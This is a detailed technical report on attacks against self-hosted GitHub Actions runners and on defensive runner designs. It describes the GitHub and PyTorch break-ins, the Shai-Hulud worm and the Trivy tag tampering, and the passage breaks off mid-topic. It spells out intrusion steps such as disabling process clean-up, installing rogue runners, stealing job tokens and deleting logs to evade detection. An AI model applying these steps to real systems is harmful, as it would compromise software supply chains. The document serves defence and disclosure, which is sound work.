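Pellitteri and Lo Prete (2026), in *How threat actors are using self-hosted GitHub Actions runners as backdoors*, describe how a worm called Shai-Hulud used runners this way in November 2025. It spread through tampered packages, installed GitHub's own runner software on developers' machines, and registered the runners to repositories the attackers could use. The attackers then sent commands through GitHub, so the traffic looked like normal development activity to network defences.

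All the controls that keep code out depend on someone's judgement or on a list that someone must keep up to date. On a persistent runner, one failure may let an intruder stay. OWASP therefore tells public projects that insist on self-hosted runners to use these controls and also to destroy the environment after each job. Charmhub's *How to comply with security requirements* describes runner software that can do both. It gives each job its own virtual machine and can refuse jobs from repositories whose settings don't require a trusted person to review the code.

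## How intruders on reused runners took tokens from later jobs

Security researchers have broken into reused runners several times and taken credentials from jobs that ran there later. The fullest accounts are of break-ins in the summer of 2023, when Adnan Khan got into machines that built GitHub's runner images and then, with John Stawinski, into PyTorch's runners. Each time, an outsider's pull request started a job that had few useful credentials. The researchers stayed on the machine after that job ended and waited for the project's own jobs to run.

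### A foothold in a company's network

In the summer of 2022, Khan and colleagues at the security firm Praetorian had tried a related attack on a client that had hired the firm to test its defences. Praetorian's *From Self-Hosted GitHub Runner to Self-Hosted Backdoor* describes how they started with a leaked personal access token, which gives a program much the same access to GitHub as the account it belongs to. They used the token to read the client's repositories and found a second token, with broader permissions, in an old version of some code.

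The client's whole organisation shared one pool of self-hosted runners, so the team needed only one repository whose workflow it could change. The team sent a job from that repository to the pool, left a program running on the machine that ran the job, and moved from that machine into the client's internal network. GitHub's runner software normally stops any process that a job leaves behind, but the team found that a job can turn this clean-up off.

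Praetorian doesn't report taking tokens from later jobs, and the team had little need to, because it already held a powerful token. The persistent runner mainly gave the team lasting access to the internal network. A single-use runner would have given it access too, but the team would have had to reach another machine before the job ended.

Praetorian advised owners to replace runners regularly and to avoid sharing runners between sensitive repositories and less restricted ones. At the time, only GitHub's most expensive plan allowed several runner groups. Owners on the cheaper business plan had to register runners to each repository if they wanted to keep repositories separate.

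### The machines that built GitHub's images

Every standard GitHub-hosted runner starts from an image, a stored template with an operating system and common tools installed. GitHub keeps the code for these images in a public repository, runner-images. Between February and July 2023, GitHub ran that repository's image builds on persistent self-hosted runners. Khan (2023), in *welcome to my blog there is more to come*, described them as "non-restricted and non-ephemeral", meaning that any workflow in the repository could use them and GitHub did not replace them between jobs.

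On 18 July, Khan proposed a one-character correction, and GitHub merged it two days later. Under the default approval setting, that merge let him start jobs without anyone's consent. He stresses on his blog, adnanthekhan, that the people who accepted the correction did nothing wrong.

Khan opened his second pull request on 21 July, shortly before the nightly image builds. It moved a routine formatting check from a GitHub-hosted runner to the self-hosted ones and installed a second copy of GitHub's runner software there. The new copy ran whatever jobs Khan sent it from his own private repository. He didn't know what firewall or monitoring software he would encounter, but the machines needed access to GitHub for their normal work. Six new runners soon appeared in his repository.

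When the nightly build began, GitHub sent the build's job token to the machine. The token had write access, and Khan copied it while the build was running. He first used it to delete the logs of his own jobs, which were the most obvious sign of the attack. By his account, GitHub had not detected the intrusion.

The builds also needed secrets, including an administrator's credentials for vCenter, which GitHub used to manage virtual Macs in an internal data centre. Khan copied the credentials and confirmed that the runner could reach the login page, but he did not log in. He reported the weakness on 22 July, and GitHub made its first repairs on 25 July. Khan removed his access on 26 July, five days after he got in. GitHub rated the problem critical and paid him $20,000 in November.

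A malicious intruder might have gone much further. The repository had a workflow that approved and merged changes automatically, using a credential that belonged to a GitHub employee. Khan concluded that he could have used his stolen token to start this workflow and merge his own code into the main branch. Because the code changed quickly and GitHub released new images from it every week, he thought a small alteration would probably have reached production before anyone noticed. It could then have run on the fresh machines that GitHub supplies to its customers.

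Khan tried none of this. He couldn't see every check between the repository and a released image, and he acknowledges that only GitHub knows whether one would have stopped him. The theft of a write token and an administrator's login is well established, but he is extrapolating, plausibly, when he says he could have poisoned GitHub's images.

The thefts depended on the machine's reuse. If GitHub had destroyed each runner after its job, Khan's access would have ended with the formatting check. He would still have been inside GitHub's network while that check ran, but the nightly build would have run on another machine.

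### Why PyTorch reused its runners

After the GitHub case, Khan and Stawinski looked for other public projects with the same weakness. They used Gato, which finds self-hosted runners by examining workflow files and job logs, and which Khan and two colleagues had released in January 2023. Gato found several persistent runners at PyTorch. The project had more than 70 workflows and typically ran over ten of them every hour, so an intruder would not have to wait long for a useful job.

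PyTorch's engineers had made the Linux GPU machines reusable because they were running short of capacity, and knowingly accepted that the machines would be "unclean", according to PyTorch's *[skip-ci] .github*, the record of one change to the project's settings. Another record, PyTorch's *ci*, gives a different reason for reusing many of the ordinary Linux machines. Creating a machine for every job meant frequent requests to Amazon and GitHub, and both companies' limits on such requests could leave jobs queued.

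The engineers later moved Windows jobs to reused machines as well. PyTorch's *Migrate jobs from windows.4xlarge windows.4xlarge.nonephemeral instances* lists the files they changed, which include workflows that build Windows programs for distribution. Reuse had therefore begun to affect these builds as well as ordinary tests, and a leftover process can do more harm in a build than in a test.

The limits on Amazon requests don't explain why the runner on which the researchers did most of their work was persistent. Its name showed that it had AMD graphics processors. According to PyTorch's guide to its CI, most of the project's self-hosted runners were on Amazon's cloud, but those for ROCm, AMD's software for such processors, were elsewhere.

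### The tokens from PyTorch's own jobs

Stawinski and Khan corrected a typo in PyTorch's documentation, and the project accepted the change. Earlier pull requests from past contributors had run without approval, so the researchers expected theirs would too. Their next pull request ran on three kinds of self-hosted machine: Linux on ARM, Linux on Intel, and Windows. On each they installed a second copy of GitHub's runner software, as Khan had done at GitHub. They confirmed that they had full administrative control of the AMD machine.

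They then waited for a job that PyTorch itself had started. One of the project's scheduled workflows ran on the AMD machine with a job token that had extensive write access to the repository. The standard action for downloading code stored the token on disk for the length of the job, so the researchers could read it. When it expired, they took another from a later job.

The intruders used the first token to delete the logs of the jobs that had let them in. They wanted a full day on the machines without a maintainer noticing the unfamiliar runs, though they doubted anyone would have noticed them among PyTorch's many jobs. They also used the token to add Stawinski's name to the title of PyTorch 2.0.1, then the latest release. This showed that they could edit an official release page, but they did not change the files on it.

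### How the tokens opened secrets on clean machines

The researchers also wanted the personal access tokens of two PyTorch bots, automated accounts that help maintain the code. The workflow that used these tokens ran only on GitHub-hosted runners, so the researchers could not have captured the tokens by waiting for later jobs on the AMD machine.

The researchers could also use the write token to reach the bots' tokens. It let them create a branch, which is a separate line of changes in the repository, and start the bots' workflow on it. GitHub doesn't let a job token alter workflow files, but this workflow ran a script stored elsewhere in the repository, and the researchers could edit that script with the token. GitHub then supplied a clean machine, gave it the bots' tokens, and ran the researchers' version of the script.

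The clean machine worked as intended, but the secrets were in the job itself, so the researchers needed to run only that one job there. They could start it because a token with too many permissions had reached a machine they already controlled.

PyTorch had, in effect, separated the bots' secrets from its reused runners, but the separation failed because a job on the less trusted machine could change what ran on the more trusted one. An owner who separates machines by level of trust therefore also has to limit the tokens that reach the less trusted group. Giving the AMD machine only read-only tokens would have closed this route to the bots' secrets, even though the machine was persistent.

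The two bot tokens gave access to more than 93 repositories in the PyTorch organisation, including private ones, with administrative rights over several. The researchers then used a similar method to take keys for the Amazon Web Services (AWS) account where the project stored releases. The table separates what they did with this access from what they believed an attacker could have done.

| Target | What the researchers did | What they said was possible |
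|---|---|---|
| GitHub release page | Changed the title of one release | Offer a malicious program as an official download |
| PyTorch's main branch | Examined how the bots merged changes | Have one bot propose hostile code and another approve it |
| Other PyTorch repositories | Listed those the tokens could reach | Hide code in a less closely watched project that PyTorch uses |
| Release storage at AWS | Listed files and confirmed that they could write to the storage | Replace release files |

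The researchers did not try to change PyTorch's main branch. Their claim that they could have rests on earlier pull requests that the bots had handled in the same way. DEF CON's *Grand Theft Actions* (2024), the description of a later talk about the research, also says they could have changed it. As for the claim about AWS, the researchers found real PyTorch releases in the storage, but they didn't know which users or download sites took files from there, so they couldn't say how many people a replaced file would reach.

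Even without those possibilities, the case is strong evidence of the risk of persistent runners. By staying on the machine, the researchers obtained a write token that their own pull request would not have given them, and they used it to get long-lived credentials. An intruder could have kept using those credentials after PyTorch cleaned every runner, until somebody replaced them.

### Meta's response

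Stawinski and Khan reported the weakness on 9 August 2023 through the bug bounty programme of Meta, which created PyTorch. Meta passed the report to a product team the next day. It had no news for the researchers in September, and in October it said it considered the problem mitigated, but they disagreed. After further exchanges, Meta paid them $5,000 on 15 December, plus 10% because the payment was late.

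Earlier in 2023, the researcher Marcus Young had already warned Meta that he had been able to run code on a single PyTorch runner. He took no tokens or secrets, but his report earned $10,000, nearly twice what Stawinski and Khan received. After his report, the project still left its other runners open to the same kind of attack, and Stawinski and Khan got in through them that summer.

Stawinski and Khan recommended requiring approval for every outside contributor's pull request, but the project added several other controls instead. When they published their account in January 2024, they had not studied these controls enough to judge them. *pytorch github misconfiguration* (2024), an entry in the security company Wiz's list of incidents, classifies the attack as research that ended in responsible disclosure.

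GitHub's design may be partly responsible. Willison (2024), commenting on the attack in his link blog, thought GitHub could make it more obvious what a maintainer grants a contributor by approving a pull request. A maintainer checking a spelling correction has little reason to think about what else the approval grants.

### PyTorch's current rules

PyTorch later published a policy, *Document CI/CD security philosophy*, that accepts reuse for some jobs and forbids it for others. It says some runners remain persistent to improve availability and make better use of the machines. Jobs from unrelated pull requests may run on such a machine one after another. The policy acknowledges that an intruder could stay there and "wait there for a binary build", meaning a job that produces a program for users to download.

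Several of the rules correspond closely to the weaknesses that Stawinski and Khan used.

| Weakness in 2023 | Rule in the policy |
|---|---|
| Outside contributors could start jobs without approval after one accepted change | Someone must approve runs for contributors who are not members |
| Programs for users could be built on reused machines | Every build and upload of such programs must use a single-use machine |
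| GitHub stored valuable bot tokens as repository secrets | The project does not rely on repository secrets |
| A write token could change a release page | Nobody should publish programs on GitHub's release pages |
| Stolen cloud keys could write to release storage | Credentials for the main download sites stay out of GitHub's secret store, and a person completes the release |

PyTorch applies the strictest isolation to releases because a hostile change there would reach users. It runs each release build on a cloud machine that it gives back when the job ends. It also forbids these builds to use the shared cache that speeds up ordinary tests, since a hostile job might have altered the files in it. PyTorch accepts that release builds are much slower as a result. The bot that merges code into the main branch must also do so on a single-use runner, and the copy of PyTorch's *SECURITY.md* policy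 that came with version 2.6.0 has the same rule.

Ordinary tests get less protection. PyTorch requires approval for non-members' jobs, with the stated purpose of preventing misuse of its expensive GPUs. To avoid having to approve too many runs, the project readily gives regular contributors write access, which makes their accounts more attractive to steal. Only administrators and the merge bot can put code into the main and release branches, which limits the damage from a stolen account.

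The policy also doesn't require read-only tokens for jobs on reused runners. If a write token reaches such a machine, an intruder could probably take it as the researchers did. The token should be much less useful to the intruder than in 2023, provided the project keeps its other rules, because it no longer gives access to powerful repository secrets or to programs that users download.

PyTorch's *Migrating a workflow from EC2 to OSDC*, an undated guide for the project's developers, describes a move from running jobs directly on rented Amazon machines to running each job in a container under Actions Runner Controller, GitHub's system for managing groups of runners. PyTorch uses both arrangements, and a setting in the workflow determines which one a job gets. Some jobs that test the project's single B200, an advanced Nvidia processor, always use the new arrangement.

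Under its published rules, PyTorch still reuses some machines. It assumes an intruder may already be on a reused runner and tries to keep anything that could alter a release away from it. That is a reasonable compromise for a project that needs scarce GPUs, but it takes a lot of discipline, because one new workflow with the wrong token could bring back part of the old problem.

### Scroll and Haskell

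Vincent (2024), in *GitHub Actions exploitation*, describes tests by the French security firm Synacktiv on two other projects whose persistent runners accepted jobs from outsiders. Synacktiv ran code on these machines and collected information about them, but Vincent doesn't report that it took tokens from later jobs.

The first project belonged to Scroll, a blockchain company. Synacktiv ran a job on one runner and found that the account running the job could become administrator without a password. On a second runner, the list of active programs showed that the runner software had been running since 2023. An intruder on that machine could have stayed undetected through many jobs.

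Vincent identifies one later job that would have been valuable to an intruder. Only people with write access could start it, and it downloaded the project's code with a token that could also write to the repository. An intruder who had stayed on the runner could have copied that token, much as Khan did. The job also logged in to another of the company's servers, so the intruder might have been able to get into that server too. Both steps are inferences from Scroll's workflow file, and Synacktiv carried out neither.

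The second project was Haskell Language Server, a tool that gives code editors information about Haskell programs. Its persistent runner also built the project's Linux releases. Synacktiv's job ran in a container but gained access to the host machine's files, including the administrator's directory. The directory listing included a file called token.txt, though Vincent doesn't say that anyone opened it or that the token in it worked.

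Synacktiv could have installed a back door and waited for a release build, according to Vincent. Haskell Language Server ran tests that a stranger could start on the same runner as builds that users would install, two kinds of job that PyTorch's policy later separated. A persistent runner is most dangerous when it runs both. Neither of Synacktiv's tests, however, was a confirmed theft from a later job like the two in 2023.

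### How many projects were exposed

SecurityWeek reported that Khan and Stawinski had identified thousands of other repositories open to the attack, but nobody seems to have published a careful count. Legit Security's *github pytorch and more organizations found vulnerable to self hosted runner attacks* lists the machine-learning library TensorFlow, Microsoft's DeepSpeed and projects of Chia Networks among those affected. Praetorian says the campaign produced dozens of reports and more than $250,000 in bounties.

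The bounties suggest that several organisations considered the problem serious. They are weak evidence of how common it was, because the researchers chose organisations that paid well. Those organisations tend to be large, with many repositories and specialised hardware, and may have been more likely than most to operate their own runners.

The figure of thousands is also only a rough guide to risk. Gato can find repositories that have used a persistent runner, but an outsider still has to get a job onto the machine. Whether they can depends on approval settings and runner groups, which the owner may have changed. What they can then steal depends on which jobs arrive later. A repository whose persistent runner receives only read-only tokens is in much less danger than PyTorch was, even though a search for such runners would find both.

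Self-hosted runners handled 0.8% of the runs in the GitHub Actions data mentioned earlier, but even that small share can involve many machines and credentials. If the same share applied to the 71 million jobs that the service runs each day, self-hosted runners would take about 570,000 of them. This is a very rough estimate, and it includes single-use runners and private projects.

A better measurement would check which public repositories use persistent runners, how they set approval, and whether later jobs have write tokens or secrets. Outsiders can see some of this in public logs. GitHub could count the rest much more reliably, since it knows each owner's approval setting and which runners receive which tokens. Without such a count, saying that the exposure was widespread among large open-source projects is safer than giving a percentage.

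### Whether criminals have done the same

In November 2025, the Shai-Hulud worm used runner software to keep access to developers' computers. Where it found a GitHub token with sufficient permissions, it registered the computer as a runner for a new public repository in the victim's account. The attackers could then send commands to the computer by posting messages in that repository.

The method is much like the one Khan and Stawinski used. Pellitteri and Lo Prete point out that the worm also turned off the runner's clean-up of leftover processes, a technique that Praetorian had documented in 2022. The worm installed the runner in a hidden directory and ran it with full administrative rights. Restarting the computer stopped the runner, because the attackers in the campaign that Pellitteri and Lo Prete studied didn't use GitHub's tools for starting it again automatically.

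The worm turned an ordinary computer into a persistent runner, even if the project had none. Moving all CI jobs to single-use runners would not have protected a developer's laptop from it. Pellitteri and Lo Prete recommend that organisations check their list of registered runners for names they don't recognise, and search GitHub's audit log for registrations that nobody authorised.

An attacker can also take credentials from later jobs by registering a rogue runner. Synacktiv's *Hijacking GitHub runners to compromise the organization* demonstrates this with a leaked credential that is allowed to manage an organisation's runners. The attacker can use it to register a machine under the same labels as the organisation's own runners, and GitHub may then send that machine the organisation's jobs, together with their credentials. The attacker doesn't have to break into an existing runner, so destroying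 the real ones after every job wouldn't help.

Shai-Hulud's operators registered computers as runners for repositories that the worm had created, not for the victims' normal projects. This gave them a back door, but Pellitteri and Lo Prete don't report that they used the runners to collect tokens from a victim's later CI jobs. The attack was therefore not a criminal version of what happened at GitHub and PyTorch, where intruders took tokens from later jobs.

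There appears to be no public case of criminals staying on a project's reused runner and stealing credentials from later jobs. Researchers carried out the confirmed thefts of this kind and reported them. This should lower an owner's estimate of how often the attack happens, but perhaps not by much, because an intruder could delete evidence of it. At both GitHub and PyTorch, the researchers used the first stolen token to delete the logs of their own jobs. An owner who later discovered a stolen key might never learn that it came from a runner.

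Criminals may also have had easier options. A poisoned package can take a job's secrets immediately, even on a new machine, and Shai-Hulud found many of its credentials on developers' own computers. An attacker who can get secrets this directly may not find a reused test runner worth the effort unless it belongs to a project as important as PyTorch.

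## Whether a single-use runner is a clean machine

The thefts at GitHub and PyTorch depended on machines that kept running after the intruder's job had ended. Owners often use single-use runners to prevent such thefts, but "single-use" describes a runner's registration with GitHub, not necessarily the machine. GitHub removes the runner from its list of available runners after one job, and the owner still has to wipe or destroy the machine.

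Suppose an owner sets an office server to register as a new single-use runner after every job. At 40 jobs a day, GitHub would list 200 runners over five days, each with one job, but all 200 would have used the same disk. Under the earlier figures, a process left behind by the first job could collect 50 write tokens, the same number as on a persistent runner.

### From a run-once option to single-use registration

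Before 2021, an owner could start the runner software with an option to stop after one job. According to Lightrun's *Ephemeral (single use) runner registrations*, a copy of a bug report, the runner sometimes accepted a second job before it shut down. That job then failed after several minutes because GitHub had lost contact with the machine.

One of the software's maintainers replied that GitHub planned to enforce the limit in its own service, and it did so in September 2021 with the single-use flag. The owner sets the flag when registering the runner. GitHub assigns that runner one job, then deregisters it. Enforcing the limit there is safer as well as more reliable, because a hostile job may be able to alter the runner software on its machine but can't change GitHub's records that way. GitHub left "any required post-job management" to the owner.

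The flag didn't change how a runner registers. It still uses a token that expires after an hour and that only someone with administrative access to the repository can create, according to GitHub's interface description as reproduced by AprovanLabs. This is why Blake needed a longer-lived credential to get a new token for every job. If the machine stores such a credential, a hostile job may find it.

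Just-in-time (JIT) registration, which GitHub added in 2023, makes it easier to keep the credential off the runner's machine. A separate program asks GitHub for a configuration for one runner, then passes it to the machine at startup. The program needs administrative access, according to AprovanLabs' *Create configuration for a just-in-time runner for a repository*, but the machine doesn't. GitHub presented this as a way to limit exposure of long-lived credentials. GitHub still removes the runner after one job, and the owner still has to clean up the machine.

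### How the Controller replaces runners

GitHub recommends Actions Runner Controller for owners who already use Kubernetes. Kubernetes runs containers on a group of machines called a cluster. Each machine is a node, and Kubernetes starts and deletes containers in small groups called pods.

GitHub's *About Actions Runner Controller* describes how a single-use runner is created and deleted. A listener program waits for GitHub to announce a job. If the owner's limits allow another runner, the listener requests one from Kubernetes. The Controller gets a just-in-time (JIT) configuration from GitHub and creates a pod, retrying up to five times if the pod fails. The runner in the pod registers itself, receives its job, and sends the log to GitHub as the job runs. When the job ends, the Controller checks with GitHub that it can delete the runner, then deletes it.

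Earlier versions of the Controller passed a GitHub credential to the pod so that the runner could register. GitHub lists ending this among the improvements in the current design. The manager's credential is no longer in the pod where the job runs, at least in the standard arrangement.

Deletion can also fail. GitHub describes a change to the Controller that adds a check for "zombie" pods, which keep running after their registrations have become invalid. A zombie pod can't receive new jobs, but a hostile process in one might still be able to use its network connection. GitHub's list of registered runners therefore doesn't reliably show which machines are still running.

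### The scale set client

In February 2026, GitHub released a public preview of the software kit it had promised for that year, called the "runner scale set client". A scale set is a group of runners that grows and shrinks with demand. The client gives the owner's software the number of runners GitHub needs and a JIT configuration for each, and the owner's software creates and destroys the machines. GitHub says the client works on Windows, Linux and macOS. In March, GitHub's *Actions Runner Controller release 0.14.0* (2026) switched the Controller to the same library.

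A single-use runner's environment is clean only if the owner's software supplies a new one for each job. GitHub overstates this in its introduction to the client, where it writes that each runner executes one job by default and that this "ensures a clean environment for every job." According to the same introduction, owners can start a runner as an ordinary process, and two processes that run one after the other on the same computer share its files.

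| Method | Who creates the machine | What registers the runner | What limits it to one job | Who cleans up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run-once option, before 2021 | Owner | One-hour token | Runner software, unreliably | Owner |
| Single-use flag, 2021 | Owner | One-hour token | GitHub's service | Owner |
| JIT registration, 2023 | Owner | Configuration for one runner | GitHub's service | Owner |
| Actions Runner Controller | Owner supplies nodes, Controller creates pods | JIT configuration | GitHub's service | Controller deletes pods, owner looks after nodes |
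| Scale set client, 2026 | Owner's software | JIT configuration | GitHub's service | Owner's software |

### GitHub's two statements about one job

GitHub's security guidance contains two statements that seem to conflict. GitHub warns owners who destroy their runners after each job that there is no way to ensure a self-hosted runner runs only one job. A few lines later, it says that JIT runners perform at most one job. In August 2026, both statements were still in the guidance for GitHub Enterprise Server, the version that companies host themselves.

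Lopes and Costi (2020), in *Explain risks of org and enterprise level self-hosted runners*, added the warning to GitHub's documentation on 10 December 2020, nine months before runners could be registered as single-use. It was accurate then, because GitHub's service could send a second job to any runner that was still connected. It remains accurate for persistent runners but is out of date for runners registered as single-use, because GitHub now says it can guarantee that such a runner gets only one job.

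However, the guarantee covers only the jobs that GitHub assigns to one registration. The owner may have other runners on the same machine, at the same time or later. An intruder can also install another runner. At GitHub, Khan's own copy of the runner software took jobs from his private repository, so a one-job limit on the original runner would not have applied to it. The old warning's conclusion, that destroying runners may work less well than the owner intends, can therefore still be right.

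GitHub also warns that reusing hardware for JIT runners can expose information from the environment, and tells owners to automate creating a clean environment. The danger presumably comes from anything an earlier job leaves where the next one can reach it, such as a file, a process or a running container, since almost every runner reuses hardware and even GitHub's own virtual machines share physical computers. Reusing hardware is much safer if the job can't control the software that resets it.

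### Runners that start before their job

A warm pool is a set of runners that start in advance and wait for work, which avoids most of the start-up delay. The Controller lets an owner choose a minimum number of idle runners. In an example from GitHub's *Deploying runner scale sets with Actions Runner Controller*, the minimum is 20. If GitHub assigned ten jobs, the Controller would aim for 30 runners to keep 20 idle.

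Runners in a warm pool can still be single-use. RunsOn's *Security* says that the company's warm machines run one job each, like its other machines, and are then terminated. A virtual machine that has waited two hours is about as clean as one that has just started, provided no job has used it. A waiting pod is less certain to be clean, because other jobs may have been running on its node while it waited.

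### Containers on a shared node

Deleting a pod removes its containers and their temporary files, but the node keeps running. A hostile job that breaks out of its container and takes control of the node can therefore outlast its pod. It may also be able to interfere with other jobs running on the node at the same time.

*Deploying Actions Runner Controller* (Muse, 2025), part of GitHub's advice on designing large installations, treats the cluster as the unit of trust, not the node, pod or container. All the jobs on a cluster should therefore need the same level of trust, so a project that wants to keep strangers' code away from its releases needs two clusters, not just two nodes. Muse also notes that the Controller adds no security features beyond those of Kubernetes and the underlying machines.

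Some jobs need to build or start containers. One way to allow this is Docker-in-Docker, which gives each runner pod its own copy of Docker. That copy has to run in a privileged container, which has much more control over the node than an ordinary container. GitLab, which offers a competing CI service, warns that a job could use privileged mode to gain full administrative access to the host. Muse advises owners never to share one copy of Docker among several runners, because jobs could interfere with each other or reach sensitive data.

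The other way is Kubernetes mode, in which the runner uses Kubernetes to create a second pod for the job's containers. The job doesn't need Docker, but the runner pod needs permission to create pods and gets access to Kubernetes secrets. Muse tells owners to require that every job run in the second pod, which has fewer permissions. If an owner turns this requirement off, a job can run directly in the runner pod and use its permissions. Muse prefers to avoid both arrangements where possible, and suggests a separate cluster for jobs that need them.

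How much an attacker gains from a break-out depends partly on how many jobs share the node. A node that runs four 20-minute jobs at a time handles 12 jobs an hour. At the 25% share used earlier, three of them would have write tokens. A node that runs 16 such jobs at a time would expose 12 write tokens an hour. Muse generally recommends larger nodes because they need fewer scaling operations, so an owner who chooses smaller nodes to limit the damage from one break-out may have to accept more overhead.

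Khan wrote on his blog, adnanthekhan, that he and Stawinski had refined techniques for exploiting many kinds of self-hosted runner, "even ephemeral self-hosted runners using Actions Runner Controller". He did not describe the method there, or say whether it gave them access to later jobs. They may have taken only what they could reach while their own job ran. Although his statement is good evidence that an attack on such runners can succeed, it is weak evidence that an intruder can move from one job to the next.

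### Disks that outlive the runner

Some owners attach a disk that survives from job to job, so a new machine doesn't have to download and compile everything again. RunsOn calls these sticky disks. By default, only its control program can manage them. An owner can turn this protection off to use an older feature, but code in any job can then read, change or delete the disks of other repositories in the same installation.

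Even with the protection on, a cache disk carries files from one job to another. An intruder can't leave a running process on the disk, but could alter a compiled file or a tool that a later job will run. Destroying the first machine doesn't help if the second one runs the altered file. An owner who wants both speed and isolation could let only trusted jobs write to the disk and give test jobs a temporary copy.

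Kubernetes mode has a similar weakness. Its original version shares files between the runner pod and the job's pod through a persistent volume, a disk that Kubernetes manages separately from the pods. GitHub tells owners to use storage that creates volumes on demand. A new volume for each runner shouldn't contain an earlier job's files, but they may still be there if the owner reuses volumes. GitHub also offers a version without these volumes, although Muse notes that the runner container must then run with administrative rights.

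Jobs may also share files through cloud storage. RunsOn separates the usual GitHub caches by repository and branch, but some build tools use the runner's own permissions to save files directly to cloud storage. Those files are shared across the installation, so RunsOn recommends a separate installation for untrusted code.

### Tampered images

A fresh machine can be compromised before its first job if an intruder has changed its image. In 2023, Khan obtained both Azure credentials for the storage used in GitHub's image builds and the administrator's login for the internal Mac data centre. He thought an attacker might have been able to change the templates for production Macs if that data centre was connected to them. He didn't test this, and he couldn't tell whether the builds he had reached were the ones GitHub later supplied to customers.

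An owner who makes custom images has to protect the same process on a smaller scale. Muse considers custom images essential in production because they let jobs start with the right tools installed. Anyone who can change an image can affect every job that uses it, so the image may deserve the same protection as a release.

Teams that buy a ready-made system still have to trust its software. RunsOn's customers rely on its control program, its images, its agent on each runner, and a small program that every machine downloads as it starts. They can build the images themselves from public templates. The startup program's source is also public, but customers need a particular licence to review the control program and the agent.

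Images also get old. GitHub warns that when a new version of the runner software comes out, single-use runners in containers may install the same update repeatedly, because each container starts from the old image. Owners can turn off automatic updates and put the new version in the image instead. GitHub stops sending jobs to a runner whose owner hasn't installed an update within 30 days, but this rule covers only the runner software, so an image can meet it and still contain an outdated operating system.

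### The program that manages the runners

Replacing persistent runners with automatically created ones requires a program to create and delete them. That program usually runs continuously and holds credentials that most jobs don't need. An intruder who takes control of it may be able to give every future job a compromised machine.

The permissions a program needs to register runners depend partly on where it registers them. A program that uses a GitHub App, an identity with specific permissions, needs administrative permission over a repository to register runners for it. It needs only permission to manage an organisation's self-hosted runners to register them for the whole organisation. The second permission is narrower but still dangerous. In a demonstration, Synacktiv used a credential of this kind to receive an organisation's jobs on a rogue runner.

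RunsOn keeps its GitHub credentials where the machines that run jobs can't read them. Since version 3.6.1, it has also prevented those machines from changing the labels that its control program uses to find and terminate them. Without that restriction, a hostile job might be able to hide its machine from the control program and keep it running.

The Controller's credentials need similar care. GitHub recommends putting runner pods in a different namespace (a division of the cluster) from the Controller's pods, but its example stores the GitHub credential in the runners' namespace. In the standard setup, a runner's Kubernetes account has no permissions, so it shouldn't be able to read the credential. In Kubernetes mode, the runner pod can access secrets, so an intruder who gained its permissions might be able to read the credential.

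### Restoring a machine or cleaning it

Instead of creating a new virtual machine for every job, an owner can restore one from a checkpoint saved before the first job. If software outside the virtual machine restores it, a job can't prevent this simply by replacing tools inside. But restoring the machine doesn't cancel a credential that an intruder has already copied.

Gitea, another code-hosting program with its own CI service, faced this problem. Gitea's *"oneshot"/ephemeral runners* describes how an intruder who stole a runner's credential could use it on another computer to receive later jobs and their secrets. Resetting the original machine would not have prevented this. A later Gitea proposal therefore combined a reset after each job with a registration that was good for only one job. An owner still needs the reset because deregistering the runner would leave the intruder's files in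 place.

Cleaning a machine from inside is less thorough than restoring it. MyNixOS's *services.github-runners.&lt;name&gt;.ephemeral* describes a setting for NixOS, a Linux distribution, that registers a single-use runner, stops it after one job, wipes two of the runner's directories and registers a new runner on the same machine. Only the registration is ephemeral, so files elsewhere on the machine may survive unless other restrictions prevent a job from writing them. The machine also has to keep a personal access token so that it can register again.

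The table compares the four designs, assuming that every runner has a single-use registration.

| Design | What the next job shares with the last | What an intruder would have to defeat to reach the next job | What the owner has to get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| New virtual machine | Physical hardware, image, any attached disk | Virtual machine's isolation, or the protection of the image, disk or manager | Destroy every machine and limit who can write to shared disks |
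| New container on a shared host | The same, plus the host's operating system | Container's isolation, which privileged mode greatly weakens | Keep jobs that need different levels of trust on separate hosts or clusters |
| Machine restored from a checkpoint | Physical hardware, checkpoint, anything outside it | Restoration software, or the protection of the checkpoint | Save the checkpoint before any job runs and restore it from outside |
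| Reused machine with a cleaning script | Everything the script doesn't remove | The script, or its list of what to clean | Keep jobs from gaining administrative control |

A new virtual machine usually gives the strongest separation, but one badly protected disk can undo much of the benefit. A new container may be good enough if all the jobs on the host come from the same trusted team, but it is riskier for strangers' code, especially in privileged mode.

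Restoring a checkpoint is probably the best compromise for owners who can't easily replace their hardware. Optiver, for example, could in principle keep an FPGA card in place and restore the virtual machine that uses it. The firm would also have to reset the card, because a checkpoint of the virtual machine might not include the card's state. A cleaning script is the weakest of the four designs against an attacker trying to stay on the machine.

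### What investigators lose

The runner software writes one log each time it starts and a more detailed one for each job. GitHub's *Monitoring and troubleshooting self-hosted runners* explains that both are stored on the runner itself, which is why GitHub wants owners of single-use runners to keep copies elsewhere. The job log on GitHub's website survives, but an intruder with a suitable write token can delete it, as Khan did. Someone who steals such a token from a single-use runner could therefore leave investigators with very little evidence.

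GitHub tells owners who use the Controller to keep logs from the Controller, its listeners and the runners. Investigators would also need to know which node each pod ran on, to identify other jobs that a break-out might have exposed. Ubicloud, which sells runners, records who started each job, when it began, how long it lasted and what hardware it used. Such records can show which jobs to examine, but not what hostile code did inside them.

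Keeping logs costs money, and Muse suggests that owners consider keeping them for less time once their system is working properly. This may save too little to be worth the risk. SolarWinds learned of its intrusion about six months after the intruders had removed their code. An owner in the same position with only 30 days of logs would have had none from the time of the attack. At 40 jobs a day, the owner would also have discarded more than 7,000 single-use machines in those six months.

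An owner can copy a suspicious machine's disk before destroying the machine, but only if a person or monitoring program notices the problem in time. Even then, the disk won't show everything that was in memory. Records of network connections are easier to collect for every job, and a job can't easily alter them if a separate system stores them. RunsOn refers customers who want to monitor network traffic and file changes to a separate security product.

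## What can still be stolen when every job gets a fresh machine

An owner who avoids all these mistakes gives every job a clean machine that disappears when the job ends. But the job still needs credentials while it runs, and malicious code in the job can copy them. Several large attacks in 2026 worked this way. The attackers didn't have to stay on a runner, because they had tampered with something that each new machine would download.

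### What the Trivy attackers looked for

Trivy checks software for known security flaws. Its maker, Aqua Security, also publishes trivy-action, which runs Trivy as a step in a GitHub job. On 19 March 2026, CrowdStrike saw a spike in suspicious scripts on its customers' Linux runners and traced them to this action. CrowdStrike's *From Scanner to Stealer* reports that attackers had changed 76 of the action's 77 release tags.

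A tag is a readable name, such as a version number, for a commit, which is a saved state of a repository. Most projects choose an action by its tag. Anyone with write access to the action's repository can move a tag to a different commit, and the release page will look the same. The attackers moved the tags to commits with about 105 extra lines of code. Those lines stole credentials, deleted their temporary files and then let the real scanner run, so the job passed and its log looked normal.

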